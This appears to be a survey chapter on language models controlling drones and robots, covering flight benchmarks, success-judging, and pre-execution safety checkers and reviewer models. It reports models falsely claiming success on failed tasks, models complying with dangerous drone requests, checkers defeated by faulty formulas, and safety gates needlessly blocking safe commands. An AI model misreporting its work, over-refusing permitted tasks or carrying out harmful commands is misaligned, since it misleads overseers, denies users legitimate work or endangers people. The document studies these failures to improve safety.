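| AerialVLA | 52.3 | 28.3 | 39.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B without training | 3.7 | 32.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 89.3 | 6.0 | 64.6 | 8.9 |

AerialVLA was the most successful earlier system, but it collided in more than a quarter of its flights. Without training, Qwen3-VL-8B came within 20 m of the target in over half of its flights but almost never ended within 6 m. The network that chose accelerations was fully trained in both Qwen tests, so the improvement between them came from better waypoints.

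Collisions also depend on that network, which estimates how much free space lies ahead of and below the drone before choosing an acceleration. When the researchers removed this estimate, the collision rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Starting the drone in a random direction instead of facing its first waypoint raised the rate to 11.6%.

The trained system still failed in about a third of flights on the one new map tested. All flights took place in a simulator, at average speeds of about 1.7 m/s, and the motion model did not include wind. Even a 6% collision rate means about one crash in every 17 flights.

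Training also works for short manoeuvres. The vision-language-action model in *UAV-Flow++* carries out commands such as flying around a car. After training on real and simulated demonstrations, it succeeded in 75.6% of 273 simulated flights. Practice in the simulator, with rewards for success, raised the success rate to 93.2%.

### Models that write the flight software

A model can avoid slow answers during a flight by writing the drone's control software beforehand. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which models write programs that make an indoor drone find and follow a person. The task has five parts: building a map of an office from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person, and following them. Andon Labs' staff wrote a reference program for each part with the help of coding agents, and a model passes a part if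 its program performs at least as well as the reference.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models tested. In its best runs, it passed every part except building the map, where it reached about 47% of the reference score, but its average run passed only three parts. Across models, average performance has lagged about six months behind the best runs.

On the real drone, Fable 5's programs detected and followed the person better than the reference programs did. But errors in the map carried over into the drone's position and route, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had mistaken for a doorway. The test used slow drones, a single office floor plan and few people, so it provides little evidence about flight outdoors or in crowds.

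### Several drones at once

Park and colleagues also had models control four simulated drones. In one arrangement, a single model chose every drone's next movement. In the other, a commander model sent each drone a written order, such as to fly to the sign at the far left, and a separate copy of Gemini Robotics-ER 2 flew each drone.

Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50.0% of 30 flights when it flew all four drones itself, and in 93.3% when it acted as commander. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 46.7% to 86.7% with the same change. With the leading models, the drones moved about 8 times a minute when one model flew them all and 29 times under a commander. Some smaller models also gave several drones the same command. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, gave all four the same image point and distance in 75% of its flight commands.

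Part of the improvement came from better pilots. Qwen3.5-2B never completed a flight with one drone, but it succeeded in 50.0% of flights as commander because Gemini Robotics-ER 2 piloted the drones. The fairest comparison is for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, whose success rate rose from 53.3% as the only pilot to 76.7% when it also commanded copies of itself.

The best commanders could reason about what the drones found. In the hardest task, the drones had to read three numbers in different places, and then one of them had to fly to the sign showing the sum. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in eight of ten flights, and no other commander succeeded more than 40% of the time. With two real drones, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in five of six flights and Claude Opus 5 in three.

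Shibu and colleagues tested many more drones, but on a much easier problem. They asked Gemini 3.5 Pro to arrange 3, 10 or 30 simulated drones in shapes such as a circle, a cube or a Christmas tree. The model received every drone's exact position as text and returned one target position per drone. Its positions were correct for every shape tested, but planning for 30 drones took about 50 seconds.

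A separate controller moved the drones and adjusted their velocities 20 times a second. It pulls each drone towards its target at a speed, in metres per second, equal to the remaining distance in metres. If two drones are less than 0.8 m apart, it also pushes each away at twice the shortfall. Suppose the model sends two drones to the same point. They approach from opposite sides and stop when the pull and push are equal:

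*d* / 2 = 2 × (0.8 − *d*)

This gives *d* = 0.64 m, so the drones stop 64 cm apart and neither reaches the target. In a harsher version of this test, the researchers sent ten drones to one point, and none collided. In another test, ten drones swapped places through the centre of the formation without touching.

Placing drones in a circle requires only a formula for evenly spaced points. The model doesn't have to find anything in an image, estimate a distance, or plan a route around obstacles. The targets don't move, and a slow answer does no harm because the controller keeps the drones apart in the meantime. In an unknown scene, the model would first have to work out the positions that *SkySim* supplies as exact numbers. The simulator also has no wind or sensor noise, and the controller keeps the drones away from each other but not from walls or trees.

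### Dangerous instructions

These tests all measure whether a model can do something useful with a drone. Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) also tested whether a model would help to cause harm, in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*. They wrote over 400 instructions asking for programs to control a drone and divided the dangers into threats to people, threats to objects, attacks on infrastructure, and violations of US aviation rules. Some instructions were openly malicious, while others were dangerous by mistake. They measured usefulness with ordinary flying tasks.

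The tests showed a trade-off between usefulness and safety. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 93.75% on ordinary tasks but only 12.5% on recognising and refusing dangerous requests and 13.7% on avoiding collisions. CodeLlama-7B scored 54.7% on refusing dangerous requests and 99.1% on avoiding collisions, but was worse at understanding instructions and writing working programs. That weakness may explain some of its apparent safety, because a program that doesn't run can't cause a collision.

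Including examples of safe responses in the prompt raised GPT-3.5-turbo's scores to 87.2% for refusals and 95.1% for avoiding collisions. Neither examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much with instructions that were accidentally dangerous. For example, one instruction was to take off, fly above a car and land. It contains no harmful request, but a drone that follows it literally may land on the car.

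The published results stop at models from early 2024. Newer models fly far better, but MissionBench, DroneCATS and KinoUAV contain no malicious instructions, so they can't show whether these models also refuse such instructions more reliably. Their collision figures show that useful flight and safe flight can improve together, as they did when Qwen3-VL-8B was trained for KinoUAV. The two don't always improve together, since AerialVLA reached its target more often than TravelUAV but also collided more often.

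## Recognising whether an action worked

A robot that checks its results can correct mistakes it could not have predicted. But in tests from autumn 2026, leading models claimed success at the end of most failed attempts, often after receiving images that showed the failure. Models that did notice a failure sometimes corrected the wrong thing or undid work they had finished.

### The feedback step

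After each movement, the model has to compare the expected state with the observed one, find which condition is unmet, and choose a correction. Suppose an arm has to put a cup 7 cm wide on a shelf. It closes its gripper and lifts by 10 cm. If the grasp worked, the fingers should be 7 cm apart and the cup 10 cm higher. But the fingers have closed completely, and the cup is still on the table, 3 cm to the left of where it was. The unmet condition is the grip, because the fingers pushed the cup aside. The correction is to open the gripper, locate the cup again and try at the new position.

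An error in this step can spoil all the movements that follow. If the model treats closed fingers as proof of a grasp, the robot moves the empty gripper to the shelf and opens it there. The model may then respond to the empty shelf by adjusting the placement, although it was the grasp that failed. If the robot returns to the cup's old position, it misses by 3 cm and may knock the cup over.

### False claims of success

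Bai and colleagues compared models' claims with the actual outcomes in 30 simulated tasks. An attempt did not end when the model reached the goal, so the model had to decide when it had finished.

| Measure (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ended in a claim of success | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| Claims that were false | 26.0 | 21.8 |
| Failed attempts that ended in a claim of success | 82.1 | 70.9 |
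| False claims made without looking again | 69.7 | 92.1 |
| False claims that a separate judge recognised as failures | 70.2 | 80.9 |

The last two rows cover 23 of the tasks. The judge was a model in a new session, given only the final images that the first model had already received. Astra judged its own attempts and recognised most of the failures it had missed while controlling the robot. A useful judge must also accept real successes, which this figure does not measure.

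Bai and colleagues added automatic checks of each grasp and placement, but these did not raise the model's success rate. The checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. Telling the model about failed actions left its success rate at 73.3%. With automatic retries the rate was 66.7%, or four fewer successes in 60 attempts, and only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

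A task can also fail even when every action in it succeeds. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that placed three dominoes with a real robot arm but didn't check the spacing between them, and the model wrongly reported that the task was complete.

### Judging from recordings

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models could judge whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. All 13 models predate GPT-6 and Claude 5.

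The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the judges tended to predict success, and more reasoning did not remove this bias. Cropping the picture to the region that showed the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points. The judges had no force or sound recordings, which might have helped them assess contact.

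*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of such errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which rated attempts from 1 to 5. The model gave a 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that had opened it. It also gave a 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel.

Specialised training helps mainly on familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained an open model as a judge on about 52,600 recordings. It reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by a robot model from its training data. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, its chance of rating a random success above a random failure was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for the model it started from, so the training brought no gain there.

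### Four failures and the evidence they lacked

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* analyses the failures that remained in simulation after Astra had studied demonstrations and received up to ten times the normal number of steps. The researchers call for checks of contact, support and alignment, and for better tracking of earlier progress. The last column of the table lists possible checks.

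| What went wrong | Missing evidence | A sensor or test that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra judged a mug hung because its handle overlapped the peg in one view | Support: does the peg carry the mug? | A side view of the peg inside the handle, or a look at the mug after the gripper lets go |
| Astra's corrections pulled puzzle pieces apart | Alignment: which gap remains, and how wide is it? | A close view from above, with each gap measured before and after a push |
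| A cup tipped over and the liquid spilled | Support: is the cup standing firmly? | A side view to detect tilt, and a scale to show how much liquid is left |
| A late adjustment pulled headphones off their stand | Memory: which parts of the task are finished? | A list of finished steps, with an image of each result |

In a RoboDojo task that involved hanging mugs, one mug ended up on the table. When Astra tried to pick it up again, it took the closing of its fingers as proof of contact. RoboDojo supplied no contact readings, but a gripper that measures how far it is open can provide some evidence of contact. Fingers that stop at the thickness of the handle have probably gripped it, while fingers that close completely have missed. Astra recovered from such errors in other attempts. It hung the mugs in none of five attempts at the normal step limit and in four of five when the limit was extended.

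In the puzzle task, Astra reported that the four pieces formed the required rectangle, but noted that the attempt had not ended. The simulator stops an attempt when the task is complete, so Astra could tell that something was still wrong, but not what. It kept adjusting the pieces but never closed the gaps. All three attempts failed, even with the extra steps. A robot in a home gets no such signal, so it might stop after wrongly reporting success.

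Astra kept pouring after the spill, even though the attempt could no longer succeed. In another task, when a peg fell to the floor, Astra classified it as out of reach and parked the arms, which at least avoided pointless movement. Outside a simulator, the robot could then request human help.

With the extension, all five attempts at the headphones task failed. They averaged almost 19 hours of computing and about $138 in tokens each. The average score rose from 8 to 40 out of 100, so the extra steps helped complete more parts of the task.

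### Removing feedback, depth and history

In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in October how much a model depends on each kind of information it receives. They used RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark distinct from RoboColosseum. With each action, the model states what it expects to see afterwards. The harness then returns new images, the robot's measured position, and a summary of how the actual movement differed from the requested one.

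The researchers withheld one kind of information at a time from GPT-6 Astra. They ran ten object-handling tasks once in each condition, and tested the effect of history separately on four layouts of a task of putting a block in a box.

| Condition | Successes | Decisions per attempt | Robot steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten tasks** | | | |
| Full information | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 118.8 |
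| No feedback on movement errors | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146.0 |
| No depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158.2 |
| No description of the gripper's shape | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 186.6 |
| **Block in a box** | | | |
| Full information | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 228.8 |
| No history | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 355.3 |

Without feedback on movement errors, the success rate fell from 90% to 80%, a difference of one task that could be chance. The rise in effort is more informative, with the number of decisions more than doubling and the average attempt taking 58 minutes instead of 33. Astra could still have worked out the errors from the images, the measured position and its own earlier commands, but having the harness calculate them apparently saved it many repeated attempts.

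In both failures without history, Astra picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful placement. These two attempts took more than three hours each, while the two successful ones took about an hour, similar to the times with history.

Keeping more history does not always help, however. In a test of 18 simulated cases, *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) kept the text record of recent steps but varied the number of earlier sets of images. The system succeeded 15 times with only the current images, 14 times with one or two earlier sets, and 11 or 12 times with three or four. The model can use a text record to check what it has tried, but an old image may show an object where it no longer is. The samples are small, and the harness comparison described earlier found a benefit from a software change that also kept every image.

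Depth readings made a clearer difference on a real two-armed robot. Astra stacked blocks without them, but repeatedly missed its grasps when folding a towel or folding a garment in half. It completed both folding tasks once Huang and colleagues added readings from depth cameras.

### Poor images and a useful hint

Comparing expected and observed states usually depends on camera images. Huang and colleagues degraded such images with lost frames, blocked lenses and noise, and tested four models on the same instruction-following tasks as before. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit.

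| Model | Normal images | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Sol did nearly as well as Astra and Opus with clear images, so that test did not predict how badly it would do without them. The scores do not show whether the models failed to find the object or failed to notice that an action had gone wrong.

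Even with clear images, a model can fail to identify what to change. When Astra had to hold a pot, it approached with its grippers poorly aligned. After the researchers added explicit instructions on how to grasp the pot, Astra took it by the handles with both grippers and held it more steadily. This is a single case, but Huang and colleagues found that most failures in general manipulation came from a limited understanding of how to handle particular objects. The four models scored 39 to 47 out of 100 on that part of the benchmark, while the leading specialised models scored 63 to 66.

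In a bowl-stacking task, all four general models scored zero, mainly because they kept trying to grasp the bowl by its rim until they ran out of steps.

### When another attempt helps

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, does permanent damage with probability *d*, and otherwise leaves the scene as it was. If the robot can keep trying, its chance of eventual success is:

*p* / (*p* + *d*)

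If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3 and there is no risk of damage, a robot that keeps retrying eventually succeeds. If each attempt also has a probability *d* = 0.1 of causing damage that ends the task, the robot's overall chance of success is 75%. This drops to 43% if the robot also wrongly declares success after half of its harmless failures. When a robot repeats a hopeless grasp, *p* is close to zero, so more attempts only add time and risk.

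Astra's successful retries usually involved a real change of method. When folding a pair of glasses with a robot hand, Astra switched to an approach from the side and lifted the glasses slightly to test its grip before continuing. It completed the task after passing the normal step limit.

In a simulated kitchen, Astra held the refrigerator door open with one arm, but the door blocked the other. When Astra let go to reach inside, the door swung shut. The robot needed to stand somewhere else, but Astra kept repeating and adjusting the same motion.

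Retries can also damage things the model is not watching. While tidying a simulated desk, Astra focused on the book in its gripper as its arm knocked other objects to the floor and its elbow pushed the monitor out of place.

Extra attempts have little downside in most simulators because the simulation pauses while the model runs and the robot does not wear out. On hardware, each attempt takes up an operator's time and risks another fall, breakage or protective stop, which raises *d*. Even a harmless failure can strain the machine. During repeated grasps with a real robot hand, a finger joint stalled under load. Astra could not measure the load directly, and its only safeguard was a temperature limit it had set itself. The hand reached that limit at 62 °C, which interrupted the attempt.

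## Checking plans and programs before the machine moves

Software can catch some errors before the motors start, when they waste only computing time. A program can enforce fixed rules on a model's plan without exception. Errors still get through when the rules are wrong or the robot's map is incomplete.

### One plan, seven checks

A model proposes a plan for putting a cup on a shelf: close the gripper around the cup, lift it, and carry it to the shelf. The harness can run seven checks on this plan, starting with the one that needs the least computation.

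| Check | Takes in | Rejects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The text of the plan | An unknown command or a missing number | A valid command with the wrong number |
| Named objects | The plan and a list of mapped objects | "The blue cup" when there are two or none | A cup with the wrong label in the map |
| Preconditions | The expected state before each step | Grasping with a full gripper | Steps that are possible but dangerous |
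| Reach and joint limits | Target poses and the arm's dimensions | A shelf 85 cm away from an arm that reaches 80 cm | Obstacles on the way |
| Collision | The whole path, the map, and the shapes of the arm and its load | A path on which the elbow hits a lamp | Objects that are not in the map |
| Simulation | The plan, the map and assumed physics | A cup that tips over on release | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
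| Human approval | The steps, or a replay of the simulation | A safe plan that nobody wanted | A 5 cm error that the list of steps doesn't show |

Preconditions usually check whether an action is possible, not whether it is safe. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot may pick up an object if its hands are empty and the object is nearby and can be grabbed. To switch on an appliance, the robot only has to be next to it, so the preconditions allow it to turn on an oven with the door open.

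Checking separately whether an arm can reach each pose can also miss a problem. An arm can often reach a pose with several sets of joint angles, so it may be able to reach two poses but not move from one to the other without letting go of the cup.

The collision check calculates the clearance at sample points along the path. A drone that moves 1 cm gets at most 1 cm closer to a fixed obstacle, so samples 10 cm apart can overestimate the smallest clearance by at most 5 cm. A program that subtracts those 5 cm can't miss a collision between samples. On an arm, the sample spacing has to be based on whichever part moves furthest.

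### Missing and ambiguous objects

Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, tested how a system matches names to objects, using 206 instructions for a robot in a simulated flat. Of these, 95 were valid. The other 111 named something the flat didn't contain (such as a piano), fitted several objects ("Go to the chair"), or contradicted the map (such as by placing the refrigerator in a bedroom). GPT-5.4-mini scored each instruction for these three faults. The system then applied fixed thresholds to the scores to determine whether the robot should go ahead, ask or refuse.

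This extra step raised the number of correct responses to faulty instructions from 87 to 98, with the improvement coming from ambiguous and contradictory instructions. It also raised the number of valid tasks that the robot needlessly stopped from 13 to 20. When instructions named missing objects, the planner did better without the scores, rejecting 37 of 40 instead of 33, probably because it looked up the names in the map. A simple baseline that matched words to object types, with no language model, also rejected 33. An ordinary lookup is therefore a good way to check whether an object exists, and the model is more useful for deciding whether a phrase like "the chair" is clear enough.

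### Two rules as formulas

None of these checks enforces a rule such as "always stay 0.5 m from people" or "do not lift until the grasp is confirmed". Temporal logic can express such rules by adding symbols for time to ordinary logic. With *d* as the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, the two rules are:

G(*d* ≥ 0.5)

(¬lift) W confirmed

G means "always", ¬ means "not", and W is a weak form of "until". The stronger form, U, would also require the grasp to be confirmed eventually, so a robot that failed to grasp the cup and safely gave up would break the rule.

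A checker converts the formulas into an automaton, whose states record what has happened so far, and runs the plan through it. The distances below are illustrative.

| Step | Grasp confirmed beforehand | Smallest *d* during the step | *d* at the end | Distance rule | Lifting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the gripper | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | Holds | Holds |
| 2. Lift the cup | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | Holds | Broken |
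| 3. Carry it to the shelf | No | 0.4 | 0.7 | Broken | Already broken |

Step 2 breaks the lifting rule because the plan never confirms the grasp. Step 3 breaks the distance rule because the arm passes 0.4 m from someone while moving. A checker that used only the distance at the end of each step would miss the second violation.

The model can repair the plan by choosing a wider route and adding a step that compares the gripper's opening with the width of the cup. The result of this comparison is not known until the fingers close, so before the robot moves, the checker can verify only that the plan includes the comparison and makes the lift depend on its success.

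The lifting formula also has a gap, because after one confirmed grasp it allows every later lift, even if the cup has since slipped out. The formula G(lift → confirmed) prevents this if the harness resets "confirmed" whenever the gripper loses the cup. The English sentence fits both formulas, so whoever translates it has to choose between them.

### Enforcing the rules, and getting them wrong

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) tested an early system of this kind on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. GPT-4 translated the rules into formulas and planned one action at a time. If an action would break a rule, the checker, called the Safety Chip, blocked it and the model received an explanation before trying again.

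When the rules appeared only in its prompt, GPT-4 obeyed all of them in 56% of runs. The Safety Chip raised this to 94%, and to 100% when experts had verified the formulas. On a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules, the figures were 34% without the chip and 100% with it. For that test, Yang and colleagues assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures.

SELP followed in 2024. As Taheri and colleagues describe it, the system samples several translations of a command and keeps the formula that most of them agree on. This vote can remove occasional errors, but not a mistake that most of the translations share. While the model writes its plan, SELP blocks any step that would make the formula impossible to satisfy.

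Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave their RoboGuard system three general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the robot's surroundings. GPT-4o then worked out which formulas applied in those surroundings, so nobody had to write a separate formula for each rule in advance. The researchers proved that the final plan always satisfies these formulas, whatever the planner proposed, but the proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right.

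The formulas a model writes can be badly wrong. In tests by Taheri and colleagues, one instruction combined a harmless request with a request to leave an oven on with its door open. RoboGuard's model wrote a formula that forbade turning the oven *off*, and the checker approved the plan. Every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard in these tests did so because of a faulty formula.

Newer models still make such errors. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a program to test whether models' formulas were logically equivalent to reference versions. In the revised version of the study, 28.4% of GPT-5.5's formulas and 23.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's differed in meaning from the reference. Neither model made syntax errors, so a format check would have caught none of these mistakes. An expert could catch them, but would need to be able to read temporal logic.

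### Missed hazards and needless refusals

A system can avoid every hazard by refusing every command, so a test has to measure both how often it accepts unsafe commands and how often it blocks safe ones. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) measured both errors for their own system, SafeGate, and four alternatives, using 100 unsafe commands and 83 safe ones. They counted a safe command as blocked if the system refused it or asked a question first.

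| System | Unsafe commands approved (%) | Safe commands blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 88.0 |
| SELP | 26.0 | 14.5 |
| RoboGuard | 39.0 | 25.3 |

SafeGate uses GPT-4o to list the hazards of the action, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. It matches each hazard to a human-written template, and fixed rules decide whether to approve, refuse or ask. Each approved command gets a contract with conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that stop the robot. The distance rule above would be the first kind of condition, and the lifting rule would be the second.

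The comparison favours SafeGate, because its developers also compiled the test and because SELP assumes that the command is safe and checks only the plan. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o. These figures cover only command screening, and Obi and colleagues report no rates for the contracts on their real robot.

In 30 more simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every command and RoboGuard approved 28. SELP approved the commands in all ten scenarios where no written rule was broken but important information was missing, such as what was in a bottle the robot had to bring to someone.

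### Rehearsal in simulation

A plan whose listed steps obey every rule can still go wrong when the robot carries them out. Zhan and colleagues checked plans in one household simulator, then had models control a robot in a more detailed one.

| Model | Plans that were safe and reached the goal (%) | Simulated runs that were safe and reached the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.7 | 41.2 |

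The two columns come from different tasks and simulators, so the drop doesn't measure exactly what a rehearsal adds. But the runs revealed hazards that a list of steps can't show, such as a phone ending up too close to water or a lit candle beside paper. The researchers attribute many of these hazards to the coordinates the models chose and to low-level controllers with no safety checks.

A rehearsal can also help repair the plan. When Claude Opus 4.7 received a program's report of which rule it had broken and where, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points within three rounds. In one case, the original plan heated food in a microwave that already contained a metal object, and the corrected plan removed the object first. The researchers ran both plans on a real arm, with an aluminium can in the microwave, and the unsafe plan broke the same rule. This confirms that the rule made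 sense on real hardware, but a single case gives little evidence of how well the simulator predicts physical movement.

Testing a plan in simulation covers only the runs that are simulated. Zhan and colleagues sampled five runs per task and merged them into a tree of possible outcomes, but they state that this method can still miss violations.

### PEACE

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone system, also called PEACE, that keeps planning, execution and safety checks separate. A language model receives the instruction, the drone's state and a list of detected objects with their 3D positions, and writes the whole mission in one call as an ordered list of commands. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is takeoff(5) and forward(3). An executor sends the commands to the autopilot one by one and calls the model again only if a command fails.

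A separate program checks every movement against an altitude range and a horizontal boundary around the take-off point. It replaces an altitude outside the range with the nearest permitted one. If a movement would cross the boundary, the program cancels the command and reports the failure. The model can then try a limited number of new plans.

Uysal and colleagues tested 108 instructions in simulation, including eight that called for safety violations, but they report no success or violation rates. Plans were most reliable when the instruction contained the numbers the command needed, such as "Fly to position x=3, y=4, z=3". Searches failed when the detector didn't find the object or the depth reading was uncertain. In longer missions, an unnoticed failure in one step could make the remaining steps fail.

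The checking program doesn't depend on the language model, so a badly reasoned plan can't take the drone outside the permitted area. But the program doesn't check for obstacles inside that area, so a flight into a wall would pass the check. Correcting the altitude could also create a collision. If the limit is 30 m and the model plans to cross a 35 m building at 40 m, the corrected command lowers the drone to 30 m and sends it into the building.

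### Review by a second model

A harness can ask another language model whether a plan is safe instead of applying formulas. SAFER, covered in the survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), does this by running a safety model alongside the planner.

Reviewers can be too strict or too lenient. In the SafeGate comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved no unsafe commands but blocked many harmless ones. When Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 review simulated runs by an agent built on the same model, it labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. Dangerous commands can often be recognized from their wording, but the hazard in a run may be an object that was there from the start, such as a metal spoon in a microwave. In that case, the agent did not remove the spoon in any of three rounds of feedback from the reviewer.

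Narrower questions seem to help. Taheri and colleagues gave each safety rule its own cycle of planning and review, then merged the plans. The reviewer never received the planner's explanation, so a persuasive argument couldn't influence it. They tested this method on 97 instructions, most of which mixed harmless tasks with a dangerous one. A response counted as correct if it did all the harmless tasks and none of the dangerous ones.

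| Arrangement, all with GPT-4o | Dangerous part in the final plan (%) | Correct response (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for one plan | 14.4 | 18.6 |
| Full system, all rules in one cycle | 2.1 | 67.0 |
| Full system, one cycle per rule | 0 | 83.5 |

The full system also completed all 40 purely safe instructions. The same model planned and reviewed in every arrangement, so the improvement came from how the system divided the work.

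Two reviews are worth less if they tend to fail together. If each model misses a share *m* of hazards and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

If two models each miss 10% of hazards (*m* = 0.1), both would miss 1% of hazards if their misses were independent, and 5.5% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Models that receive the same images are unlikely to be independent, because neither can see a cable hidden behind a box, and both may misjudge the same distance. Checking the same images again can still correct oversights, as when GPT-6 Astra recognised most of its own false claims of success in a new session. For hidden objects and misjudged distances, a second camera angle or a depth reading is likely to help more than a second model.

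### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask a person for help, but a model's stated confidence does not reliably indicate when it should. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a system called KnowNo.

In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model writes four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns each a probability. To find out how far to trust these probabilities, the researchers first collect *N* example situations and label the correct option in each. Every example gets a score:

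score = 1 − *p*(correct option)

They sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up, where *ε* is the error rate they accept. If this score is *q*, the robot keeps every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − *q*. It acts if only one option remains and asks for help if several do.

With 400 examples and *ε* = 0.15, the threshold is the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.9, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.1. When the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and has to ask.

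The guarantee is that, for a new situation from the same distribution as the examples:

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − *ε*

This probability is an average over both the choice of examples and new situations. For one fixed set of examples, Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, which makes the guarantee hold with 99% confidence. The guarantee applies to completed tasks only if the person answers correctly, the description of the scene is accurate, and the robot can carry out the chosen step.

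Meeting an overall success target of 85% doesn't guarantee that rate in every kind of situation, or when the robot acts without asking for help. A robot would meet the target if it asked for help in 67 of 100 situations and got all of them right, then acted alone in the other 33 and got 15 wrong.

In a test with a real kitchen robot, KnowNo had a target of choosing a correct step in 85% of trials and did so in 87%. The robot completed the task in only 76% of trials because some grasps failed, which the guarantee doesn't cover. It asked for help in 67% of trials. In a sorting task with several steps and a target of 75%, KnowNo needed help at least once in 92% of trials.

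These results come from a 2023 model, PaLM 2. A model with better probabilities can meet the same guarantee with fewer requests for help, and *CoFineLLM* (2025) introduced a training method for this. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) applied the same kind of calibration to translating instructions into temporal logic.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the need for similar examples is harder to meet in long tasks. KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of steps, so it accounts for how each action affects the next situation. But a robot that moves to a different kitchen still needs new examples.

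### What a proof about a plan covers

RoboGuard produced no rule about people when its map contained none, and added one only after the robot had found somebody. Until then, a path through an unmapped person would have satisfied every formula, and the proof would have been valid. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as a limitation of their method.

Small position errors matter too. If the map puts a person 0.6 m from the arm's path but can be wrong by 0.2 m, the real gap may be only 0.4 m. If the formula requires 0.7 m on the map, the real gap will be at least 0.5 m, as long as the error never exceeds 0.2 m. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* also covers reachability analysis, which similarly allows for uncertainty in movement. It calculates the states a robot could end up in and rejects a plan if any of them is unsafe, but the result depends on the model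 of the robot's motion. Likewise, a plan that passes in a simulation with a dry cup hasn't been checked for a wet one that slips.

A map that was correct when the plan was checked can also go out of date while the robot is moving. Someone 2 m from the arm who walks towards it at 1 m/s comes within 0.5 m after 1.5 seconds. If carrying the cup to the shelf takes three seconds, the robot breaks the rule even though its plan passed the check, unless something measures the distance again during the movement.

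## Limiting commands while the machine moves

Remeasuring distances during a movement helps only if the machine can react in time. Language models are too slow for this, so the machine needs a separate program that can slow, change or stop a movement within a fraction of a second. Such programs prevented most collisions in some tests, but they need accurate position data and don't check whether the movement serves its purpose.

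### Stopping distance

A machine keeps moving at full speed until it reacts, and then covers more distance while it brakes. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a braking rate *b*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*)

Suppose a drone flies at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², and so needs 0.5 m to brake. If it has to wait 6.2 seconds for a language model to react to an obstacle, it flies 12.4 m before braking and stops after 12.9 m. With a local program that reacts in 0.1 seconds, it stops after 0.7 m. If the drone's sensors reach only 3 m ahead, it can safely fly at about 4.5 m/s with the local program, but at less than 0.5 m/s with the language model.

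The calculation should use the longest likely delay instead of the average. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (September 2026), Llama 3.2 Vision took an average of 5.67 seconds and a maximum of 8.36 seconds to answer during simulated flights. At 2 m/s, that difference adds more than 5 m to the stopping distance.

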